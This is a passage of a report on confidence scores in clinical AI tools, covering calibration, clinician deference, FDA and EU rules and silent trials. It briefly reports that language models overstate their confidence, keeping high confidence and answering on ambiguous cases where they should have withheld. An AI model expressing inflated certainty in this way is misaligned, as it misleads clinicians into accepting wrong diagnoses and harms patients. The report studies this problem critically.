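The text gives the overrides at 90% to 99% confidence as 390 of 2,298, which would be 17%, but the 390 appears to be a misprint. The paper reports 2,227 overrides in total, 2,187 of them at lower confidence levels, so the correct count must be about 40 and the 1.7% is right.

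Even perfectly calibrated confidence would not justify accepting so many of these diagnoses unchecked. If the 2,298 ratings were calibrated and averaged 95%, about 115 of the diagnoses would be wrong. The formula overrode only about 40, so it would have accepted at least 75 wrong ones. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the paper reports how many diagnoses passed at each confidence level but not how many were correct.

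A doctor couldn't use this formula on a new patient, because it needs the recorded diagnosis. A doctor who already has a reliable diagnosis has little need for the model's. The model also worked from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, when they know far more than they did at the start. The cases came from real patients, but the study compared the model's diagnoses with the hospital's records and did not track how those diagnoses affected patients.

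Yu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call their system a proof of concept and say it needs prospective clinical validation. They also want experts to rate its transparency, and they plan to compare its overrides with physicians' in real time. They reasonably demand stronger evidence when an explanation is weak, and a written rule is easier to audit than a doctor's vague sense that the model seems sure. But the study does not show that the model's confidence was calibrated.

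It also can't show whether newer language models are better calibrated than Qwen 2.5. A more accurate model may still overstate its confidence. Suppose an old model is right 70% of the time but reports an average confidence of 80%, while its successor is right 85% of the time but reports an average of 98%. The gap has grown from 10 to 13 percentage points. A hospital would have to repeat the check for the model it uses, and again when the supplier replaces that model.

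### How often anyone checks

Hospitals commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Even strongly negative results may not lead hospitals to switch. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations were using the revised sepsis model by August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, but more than 100 still used the first version. Some of those may have tested it locally and found it worked well enough.

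Research on new models has a similar gap. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found that fewer than half of the studies it covered reported external validation, and that tests on new patients as they arrived were rare. Many of the models came from the same few public databases, including the one that Yu and colleagues used. Two studies that share a database may provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

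Even researchers who test a tool pay less attention to calibration than to ranking. Patel and colleagues collected the AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and share of correct alerts for Epic's tools, but not calibration. Tuttle and colleagues did not measure calibration, and Wong and colleagues put their calibration plots in a supplement. Only one of the three 2026 studies of the revised sepsis model, by Dutta and colleagues, reports a calibration error in the main article.

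Makers may share more with customers than with the public. In response to the Michigan study, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that customers could see the sepsis model's full formula, accuracy figures and training details. This helps hospitals that have their own data scientists, but not outside researchers trying to compare products or patients trying to find out how well a tool works.

Local testing can be done in months. Tuttle and colleagues recorded hidden scores for two and a half months, and Dutta and colleagues for five and a half. Small hospitals need longer because they see too few cases. Dutta and colleagues' study included two critical-access hospitals (small, mostly rural hospitals), which together had 102 sepsis cases in that time. At that rate, the pair would need about 11 months to reach the 200 cases suggested for a precise calibration curve. Under the Medicare definition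 of sepsis, they had only 19 cases and would need nearly five years, by which time the maker might well have replaced the model.

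## Does showing a confidence score make clinicians defer?

A misleading score can harm patients only if it changes what clinicians do. The claim that unvalidated scores help turn advice into decisions has four parts: clinicians see a score, they accept the output more readily when the score is high, the score overstates the tool's reliability, and clinicians or their hospital use it to decide which cases nobody needs to check. There is good evidence that many tools show scores and that some scores are wrong. The evidence that high scores make clinicians more likely to accept the output is mixed, and the weakest part of the claim is that people use scores to skip checks.

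### What clinicians see

Of the 130 tools that Gray and colleagues reviewed, 90 expressed uncertainty in some form, usually as a single number. Sixty-eight used a plain statement such as a 70% risk of a condition, and a few added a range. A risk of 31% with a range of 29% to 33% is a stable result, while the same 31% with a range of 5% to 95% is of almost no use to a doctor. Most of these tools would display only the 31% in both cases.

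Many tools also turn the number into a label, and 51 of them sorted patients into levels such as low and high risk. Only 35 papers explained how the categories were chosen, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs. One tool labelled any risk below 50% low and any risk above 75% high. If a sepsis tool used the same cut-offs, it would label a patient with a 45% chance of sepsis "low risk". Gray and colleagues worry that a doctor might think a "high risk" label shows what the correct decision is. Only one of the 130 papers tested how an "unsure" output affected decisions.

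The review covers papers published up to March 2024 and includes tools that developers had simply made public, so it doesn't show what a typical hospital screen looks like today.

### Does a high score raise acceptance?

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) provides little support for the claim in its abstract that high confidence scores substantially increased clinicians' trust and led to over-reliance. Twenty-eight US clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images, first alone and then with four versions of an AI system that was right about 80% of the time. The first version gave only a diagnosis, and the other three added a probability for each possible diagnosis.

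The evidence that low scores made clinicians more cautious is clearer than the evidence that high scores made them more trusting. Compared with no score, a score of 90% or more raised trust by 0.10 points on a five-point scale and agreement by 0.11, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Scores below 90% lowered trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19, and these differences are less likely to be due to chance. Clinicians also spent longer on images with low scores.

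The evidence for over-reliance is that clinicians' accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence scores. This fall was statistically significant (p = .020, meaning a 2% chance of a difference at least this large if scores had no effect). But the paper also reports a much larger fall with low scores, 8.7 points, as not significant (p = .675). For both results to be right, the estimate for high scores would have to be more than 30 times as precise as the one for low scores, yet for trust, agreement and time the two estimates were about equally precise. Either the two falls or the two p-values may have been swapped. If the falls were swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points with high scores, but if the p-values were swapped, the significant fall came with low scores.

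Another weakness of the study, which no correction could fix, is that the scores came from the model itself. Images with low scores may have been harder, and clinicians might have hesitated over them even without seeing the scores. The version without scores always came first, so practice could also have affected the comparison.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided both problems by randomly assigning people to see different confidence scores, but their participants were lay people recruited online. In the first experiment, 126 participants said whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only the scores differed.

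| Average score shown | Advice adopted | Misuse (following wrong advice) | Gain in accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

Raising the average confidence score from 70% to 80% made people follow more wrong advice and reduced the benefit they got from the AI by more than a third. Only 26% of the people who saw the inflated scores noticed that they were too high. Misuse was also common when the average score matched the AI's accuracy, so better scores would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

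In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants when the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. 74% recognised the overconfidence, and misuse fell to 31.6%. But participants also rejected more correct advice, and their gain in accuracy (8.0 points) was not detectably larger than the gain without the warning. This is good evidence that inflated scores can change behaviour, but doctors know far more about their patients than most people know about city skylines, and they have more to lose by being wrong.

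### What happened with radiology residents

Two studies from 2026 come closer to clinical work. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, some residents saw a suitable estimate and others saw one that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents early in their training chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with suitable estimates and 45.3% of cases with wrong ones. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

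The early-stage residents had less confidence in the AI's estimate when it was wrong (median 3 out of 5) than when it was suitable (median 4), yet many still chose the wrong management. We can't attribute this to the percentage alone, because a written interpretation with the same error always accompanied it, and nobody saw the advice without a percentage.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, tested a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and rates suspicion as none, low, medium or high. Ten residents assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw the images again, with the AI's output and their own earlier answers.

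The residents changed their BI-RADS grade in 5.4% of readings when the AI found nothing and in 20.0% when it reported high suspicion. In the high-suspicion group, 63 of the 66 changes were upward, toward the AI's label. Across all 216 changed grades, 131 moved closer to the grade two experts agreed on and 80 moved further away.

The residents' average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16 out of 5, while their exact agreement with the experts went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In 325 readings, a resident kept the grade and changed only the confidence rating. For 271 of these (83.4%), the reason given was trust in the AI over the resident's initial judgement.

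That may be deference, but the form's only other options were that the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding, or that the reason was something else or unclear. A resident who felt reassured because the AI agreed with them had no better option. The study also had no group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from taking a second look.

### When the score is too high

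Epic's revised sepsis scores don't match patients' actual risk, and Yu and colleagues did not show that their language model's confidence was calibrated. A language model's confidence may be least reliable when doctors most need a warning. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on cases with ambiguous or missing clinical information and found that their confidence stayed high and they gave answers they should have withheld.

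This matters more if clinicians respond more strongly to low scores than to high ones, as Rezaeian and colleagues' results suggest. An overconfident model might then do most of its harm by not showing the low scores that would have made a doctor look again. No study here tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

A doctor also can't tell from the screen whether anyone has validated a confidence score. Vinas and colleagues think most of the physicians in their drug experiments probably assumed the AI had been validated. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

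### From a high score to no check

None of these experiments shows clinicians using a score as a cut-off above which they stop checking. Rezaeian and colleagues' study gives a small reason to doubt that they do, since clinicians spent about as long on images with high scores as on images with none. But those clinicians had only ten images at each stage and no patients waiting. The arbitrary cut-offs in Gray and colleagues' review show that developers divide patients into categories, but they don't show that clinicians ignore everyone in the "low risk" group.

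If hospitals use scores this way, poor calibration becomes much more dangerous. Suppose a tool gives 600 of its 1,000 outputs a confidence score of 95% and the other 400 a score of 60%. Doctors catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. In the right-hand column below, only 80% of the outputs scored at 95% are correct.

| | Scores calibrated | High scores too high |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors among outputs scored 95% | 30 | 120 |
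| Tool errors among outputs scored 60% | 160 | 160 |
| Errors adopted if the doctor checks all 1,000 | 38 | 56 |
| Errors adopted if the doctor checks only the 400 low scores | 62 | 152 |
| Errors adopted if the doctor checks 400 at random | 129 | 190 |

A department that trusted the scores and stopped checking high-scoring cases would expect to accept 24 more errors. If the high scores were inflated, it would accept 96 more, and it wouldn't find out unless somebody reviewed those cases.

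The last row shows that a doctor with time for only 400 checks does better by checking the cases with the lowest scores than by choosing at random, even when the high scores are inflated. Scores that rank outputs well are enough for deciding which cases to check first, but deciding how many can safely go unchecked also requires the scores to be calibrated.

### Deference without a number

Clinicians can follow wrong advice without seeing a confidence score, which is a serious objection to blaming scores for deference. Suggested grades misled radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, and a study of autism referrals suggests a similar effect, though with much less data. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines relevant behaviours in a child's records and suggests whether the child has autism,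 without showing probabilities. Each of 21 clinicians and trainees judged four cases, two of them with the software.

Participants were right in 20 of 32 decisions (62.5%) when the software's suggestion was correct and in 4 of 10 (40.0%) when it was wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, and ten decisions is a very small sample. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had not finished their medical training were wrong in all four of their decisions, while those who had finished were right in four of six.

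In one of those cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism, which contradicted the software's suggestion. Four of the six participants who saw the suggestion got the case wrong, as did three of the six who worked without the software, so the suggestion may have made little difference.

Participants were also more confident in their decisions with the software, averaging 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.09 without it. The increase narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .058), although the paper's discussion calls it significant. Their confidence was about the same whether the suggestion was wrong (1.40) or right (1.31).

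Being told that advice comes from an AI may be enough to make some doctors more confident. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when told the advice came from an AI than when told it came from a human. Physicians in other specialties showed no clear difference.

A language model can also seem certain because its answer reads well or cites sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions with citations. Forty-six physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

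The citations seemed to matter most when a physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in 8 of 23. A citation can therefore have much the same effect as a high confidence score. But the researchers did not assign the citations at random, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think a source supported it.

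### When following the tool is reasonable

Chanda and colleagues' figures also show that deference isn't always a mistake. In 144 cases, the physician saw a supporting source and either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. CORA was right in 121 of these cases (84%). After seeing its answer, the physicians were right in 101, which is 20 fewer than if they had always switched to CORA's answer.

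A physician who knew only these totals would sensibly follow CORA. But always switching would also have meant giving up 23 correct answers, and the apparent support didn't show physicians which ones. Calibration makes it reasonable to rely on a tool more, but it does not replace checking, because even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't show which individual answers are wrong.

### Clinicians who are hard to persuade

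Some clinicians rarely follow the tool when it disagrees with them. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The corresponding figures for physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were 64% and 65%. The tools and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't explain why one group was so much more willing to change its mind, but it does show that generalising from a single experiment is risky.

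In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experts stayed more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was accurate. The paper suggests showing confidence scores in real time as one way to overcome doctors' reluctance to follow correct indications. That could help if the scores are calibrated, but inflated scores could persuade doctors to give up a sound judgement.

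The wider literature is similarly divided. Of 57 studies with findings on trust, Strong and colleagues count ten that described over-reliance or related biases and five that reported neutral or mixed results. Others found that clinicians relied on AI too little.

### Cause, amplifier or justification

An unvalidated score probably makes clinicians defer more, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of deference, because clinicians also follow wrong advice that comes without a score. Li and colleagues showed that inflated scores can make lay people follow more wrong advice from an equally accurate AI. Their experiment doesn't show the same effect in clinicians, for whom there is better evidence that low scores cause hesitation than that high scores cause deference.

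Clinicians may also use the score to justify a decision after the fact. A doctor who would have signed anyway can point to the 95% if anyone asks, as the nurse practitioner in the opioid case may have done with the Narx Score. The residents who kept their grade but became more confident fit this explanation, though they may just have found the AI's agreement reassuring. If clinicians use a score only as a justification, hiding it would change the reasons they give but not their decisions.

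These roles can also change over time. A doctor might at first use a high score to justify a decision after a full check, and a year later skip the check because the score is high. Removing the scores would not fully solve this, because clinicians could still defer to the tool's advice and would lose the low scores that seem to make them look again.

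## How do regulators and courts tell support from decision?

In the United States, the legal line between support and decision depends mainly on what a tool's maker intends and how it designs the tool. The EU's highest court has asked how heavily other people rely on a score. That is closer to asking who decides, because advice usually becomes the decision after the sale, in hospitals the maker doesn't run.

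### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. As the FDA explains in its guidance, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
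- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

Software for diagnosis or treatment remains a device if it fails any of the four criteria. Stroke-detection software, for example, fails the first because it analyses scans, so the FDA reviews it and could warn hospitals about its misuse. A tool that meets all four can go on sale without FDA review. The maker judges for itself whether its tool meets them, although it can ask the FDA for an opinion.

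The criterion on independent review comes closest to testing whether a clinician could refuse the tool's advice. The FDA gives the example of software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The maker names the guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's details match them, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The decision isn't urgent, and the intended health care professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines.

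A hospital can easily undermine that expectation. If it shortens appointments, doctors may start choosing the first treatment on the list without opening the guideline, and the software will still meet the criterion.

Even a maker that knows about such a change may not have to act on it. Under an FDA regulation revised in 2021, knowing that clinicians use a cleared device for another purpose does not by itself change the maker's intended use. This is reasonable because doctors may lawfully use devices in ways the FDA hasn't reviewed, and a maker can't supervise every ward. But it means a tool's legal status can stay the same when its use changes.

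The test also covers tools that make no decisions. Software that measures a nodule on a scan is a device even if a radiologist checks every measurement. A hospital can therefore learn from a tool's device status whether the FDA has authority over it, but very little about how much influence the tool has.

### What changed in January 2026

In its guidance, the FDA explains how it reads the criteria, but the guidance does not bind the agency or the public. The FDA published a strict reading in September 2022 and a looser one on 6 January 2026. On 29 January it replaced the 2026 guidance with a corrected version, which removed some leftover wording about urgent decisions.

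| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Makes the software a device | Still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the FDA won't enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a particular disease | Makes the software a device | The FDA treats some scores in the same lenient way |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the criterion on recommendations | Fail the criterion on independent review |
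| Automation bias | A reason to prefer lists of options | A reason for concern about urgent decisions |

Under the FDA's new policy of "enforcement discretion", a tool that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it as one. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that this has the same effect for developers as an exemption, except that the FDA can withdraw its discretion later. Law firms have sometimes been unclear about this legal status. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device", which would put it outside the FDA's authority.

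The FDA now accepts a score that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, because the doctor would have too little time to review the basis for the score. But at a town hall in March, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that some predictions about the next 24 hours meet the criterion, according to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software that sounds an alarm for sepsis still counts as a device.

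The FDA treats urgent decisions differently because of automation bias. When a clinician has to act quickly, the agency writes, "there is not sufficient time for the user to adequately consider other information". Cooley objects that the FDA cites only one paper for this concern, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. The objection is fair, but better evidence exists, such as Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with a countdown.

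The FDA judges urgency by the medical task, so its approach misses much of the time pressure in a hospital, which comes from the workload. A doctor with 40 seconds left in an appointment has no time to review an estimate of ten-year heart risk, even though the estimate is never urgent.

### What a maker has to say about validation

Tools with unvalidated scores should in principle have trouble meeting the criterion on independent review. In the kidney example, the FDA expects "a plain language description of the underlying algorithm development and validation". In another FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the criterion. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the label omits whether the validation data were independent of the training data and how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity. Without those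 details, the FDA writes, "the HCP will not be able to assess if the results are generalizable".

This demand is sensible, but it asks makers only for a description. The FDA sets no minimum calibration for a score, and if the maker decides that its tool qualifies, nobody at the agency reads the description before the tool goes on sale. A maker could honestly report that it had tested its score at one hospital and never checked calibration, and a doctor might not notice the problem. Gonzalez and Newberger also think the 2026 text lets makers disclose less than before, because the FDA now recommends a summary of the general approach and warns against information overload.

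Deoras said that a tool built on a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. That review is harder with a language model because the reasons it writes out are not an independent check on its answer. A link to a guideline is better, provided the doctor opens it and the guideline supports the answer.

Makers could test whether doctors do this. The FDA says such usability testing may sometimes be necessary, but Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations on what the testing should show. So there is no agreed way to measure the part of the American test that bears most directly on whether software makes the decision in practice.

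### Was the stricter rule worth keeping?

According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 guidance seemed to require developers to provide a list of options for every situation, even when only one was clinically appropriate. If a guideline recommends a single antibiotic for a patient with a particular infection and allergy, a developer who added two worse drugs to satisfy the FDA would give the doctor more to read and more chances to choose the wrong drug.

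Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, also argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote, and that these held back useful software. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent* reports that the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson made this complaint about the condition on urgent decisions. His complaint still applies to the 2026 guidance, because the FDA kept that condition and moved it to another criterion. It is hard to know how many tools the old rules stalled, because there is little record of products that nobody built.

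In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue against the change. They expect that many generative AI tools that probably needed FDA sign-off under the old policy could now reach clinics without it. They also argue that AI is much worse at expressing uncertainty than at solving diagnostic puzzles, and that companies may have little incentive to build more cautious systems unless a regulator makes them. They add that explaining an output isn't enough, and that researchers still have to find out how much information a doctor needs from the tool, and when.

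Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA used to be too conservative about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

That worry is strongest for one of the FDA's own examples, software that normally lists several possible diagnoses but may show only one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". If the software uses its own probabilities to determine this, the confidence score controls whether the doctor sees any alternatives.

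Suppose the software shows a single diagnosis whenever its confidence score passes a cut-off. If its scores are too high, more of these diagnoses will be wrong than the maker expects, and whenever one is wrong, the correct diagnosis will be missing from the screen. The software would also show single diagnoses more often than a well-calibrated tool, and so look more decisive.

A maker could avoid this by checking calibration before choosing the cut-off. But Covington notes that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate" or explained how developers should decide when a single recommendation qualifies. The old rule served patients with one good option poorly, but it kept the alternatives visible for other patients. Doctors may not have looked at those alternatives, and the experiments described earlier don't settle whether a list protects anyone from a wrong first suggestion.

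The new policy may not last in its present form. The FDA issued it without first seeking public comment, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) suggests that opponents could challenge it in court on that ground. The firm also reports that then-commissioner Marty Makary planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's digital health guidances and introduce a new framework for AI.

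### The short life of the model card

For a time, a separate American rule required some developers to tell users how they had tested their predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for electronic record software, issued the rule. Certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

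In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) revised its certification criteria to cover "decision support interventions". Developers had to give users access to information about each predictive tool they supplied, in a summary known as a model card. According to Healthcare Dive, the card includes how to use the tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains it. The card also covered validation, including tests on data from outside the developer's own sources. The requirement took effect at the end of 2024. The rule set no standard of accuracy, but it let hospitals check this information before relying on a tool's score.

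ONC proposed abolishing the cards a year later. It said they had not been shown to be clinically useful and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the requirement, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports.

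The final rule came out in October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, but it went ahead with its proposal on decision support. The rule removes all the disclosure requirements for decision support and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). HHS, the health department that includes ONC, expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

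ONC's argument about utility is partly reasonable if model cards were meant for doctors on busy shifts, who were never likely to open them. The people who choose a hospital's software are a better audience, because they have weeks to read the cards, and seeing no external validation could change what they buy or persuade them to run their own test. Two years is also a short time to demonstrate a clinical benefit.

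Some duties remain, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. The FDA still recommends that makers describe their validation if they want to meet the independent-review criterion. But from 2027, a hospital that wants a full account of how a health-record company tested its risk score will often have to ask for it in the contract, which is easier for a large hospital system than for a small rural hospital.

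### When the score is itself the decision

American courts mostly address the distinction between support and decision indirectly. In malpractice cases, they consider whether the doctor took proper care, and the Lokken case depends on what an insurer promised in its plan documents. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the distinction directly in December 2023, in a case about credit.

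SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The company described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Makers of advisory medical software could make a similar argument.

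The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court ruled that calculating a score can itself be such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

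The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made.

To rely on the ruling in a medical case, a patient would first have to show that a tool had used their personal data to score them and that the result affected them significantly. Neither should be difficult if a hospital refused them treatment. They would also have to address the ruling's reference to contracts, since a doctor's choice of treatment isn't obviously a decision to make or end a contract.

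Proving that the doctor drew strongly on the score would be harder, because a doctor and a tool can agree for good reasons. Suppose doctors refuse a rehabilitation place to 95 of 100 patients with low scores, which resembles the German court's finding about loans. If doctors who hadn't seen the score would have refused 90 of the same patients, the score made little difference. If they would have refused only 40, it led to 55 more refusals. A court might be satisfied with the 95 refusals alone, but comparing them with what doctors would have decided without the score gives much better evidence of its effect.

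The roles also differ, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas a hospital often both runs the tool on its own patients and makes the final decision. The gap between two companies that the ruling closed doesn't exist in that case, so the patient would have to argue that the hospital's own decision was solely automated. European data protection authorities have said in guidelines on Article 22 that a decision can still count as solely automated despite a token human gesture, and that the person reviewing it needs the authority and competence to change it. Their test is close to the one used here for a de facto decision, but it doesn't mention time.

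The closest medical parallel to SCHUFA would be an outside company that scores patients and sends the scores to doctors and pharmacies, as Bamboo Health does with NarxCare. The GDPR doesn't protect American pain patients, but a similar service in Europe would clearly be open to challenge under it.

If such a case succeeded, a tool sold as advice could turn out to need a legal basis that nobody had arranged, because of how its customers used it. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only under certain exceptions, and it is stricter about health data, which generally require either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The tool's maker might find the ruling unfair, because it may not know that one hospital's doctors have stopped checking the output. SCHUFA could at least see that banks wanted its scores in order to decide on loans.

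### Europe's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act aims to address over-reliance before disputes reach court. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article also mentions automation bias by name, and requires developers to enable users to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, particularly when it gives recommendations for a human to decide on.

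The EU AI Act covers many of the tools that American law exempts. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, and EU device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. EU law has no direct equivalent to the Cures Act's exemption for reviewable advice.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This covers more of daily practice than the American criteria, which concern what the maker intended. A hospital that punished nurses for questioning an alert would struggle to claim that they had authority over it.

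Awareness is a modest goal, however, since a warning on the screen won't give a doctor more time with each patient. The Act doesn't say how often people must catch a tool's errors for oversight to count as effective, so regulators will face the same measurement problem as the FDA.

They will also have to wait for the oversight duty to apply to medical devices. It was due to do so from August 2027, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 August 2028. Tools already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an older tool for years without the maker having to meet the new design rules, even if doctors there had long been treating its output as a decision.

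## What keeps a tool advisory in practice?

Hospitals can take steps to keep a tool advisory without waiting for regulators. They can test its scores before displaying them, ask clinicians for their own view before showing them the tool's output, or have the software withhold doubtful outputs. Experiments offer some support for these measures, but each takes time or creates new errors. The alternative is to openly authorise the tool to make decisions, after a trial that tests it in that role.

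### Testing and recalibrating before anyone sees a score

In a silent trial, the tool runs on a hospital's new patients while clinicians work without seeing its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one of a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage that needs surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 in the developers' own test. In the silent trial this fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model labelled every kidney as blocked.

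The patients were younger than those in the training data, and the team first suspected that this was the cause, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main cause was the file format, which a doctor could hardly have guessed from the model's output. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

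*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients on site. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for silent trials, wants them to be mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

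A silent trial gives the hospital a record of how clinicians decided without the tool, which is hard to reconstruct once everyone is using it. The trial can't show how clinicians will react to the tool, because they don't see it during the trial.

The hospital can also use the silent period to correct the scores. The usual method fits a line to its own patients' outcomes:

corrected log odds = *a* + *b* × log odds of the tool's score

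In the earlier example of scores that were too extreme, *a* was 0 and *b* was 0.63. With those values, a score of 99% becomes 95% and 90% becomes 80%. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends using 6 to 12 months of the hospital's own admissions and checking the result every quarter. The hospital's data team can do this without access to the model's internals.

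If two places differ mainly in their base rates, changing *a* alone may be enough. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* did this for a model that predicts enlarged heart arteries in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The complication affected 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. Moving from the lower rate to the higher one multiplies the odds by about 4.4, so a score of 10% becomes 33%.

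Small hospitals may have too few cases to estimate even these two numbers well. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* proposes enlarging small local datasets through data augmentation as a partial remedy.

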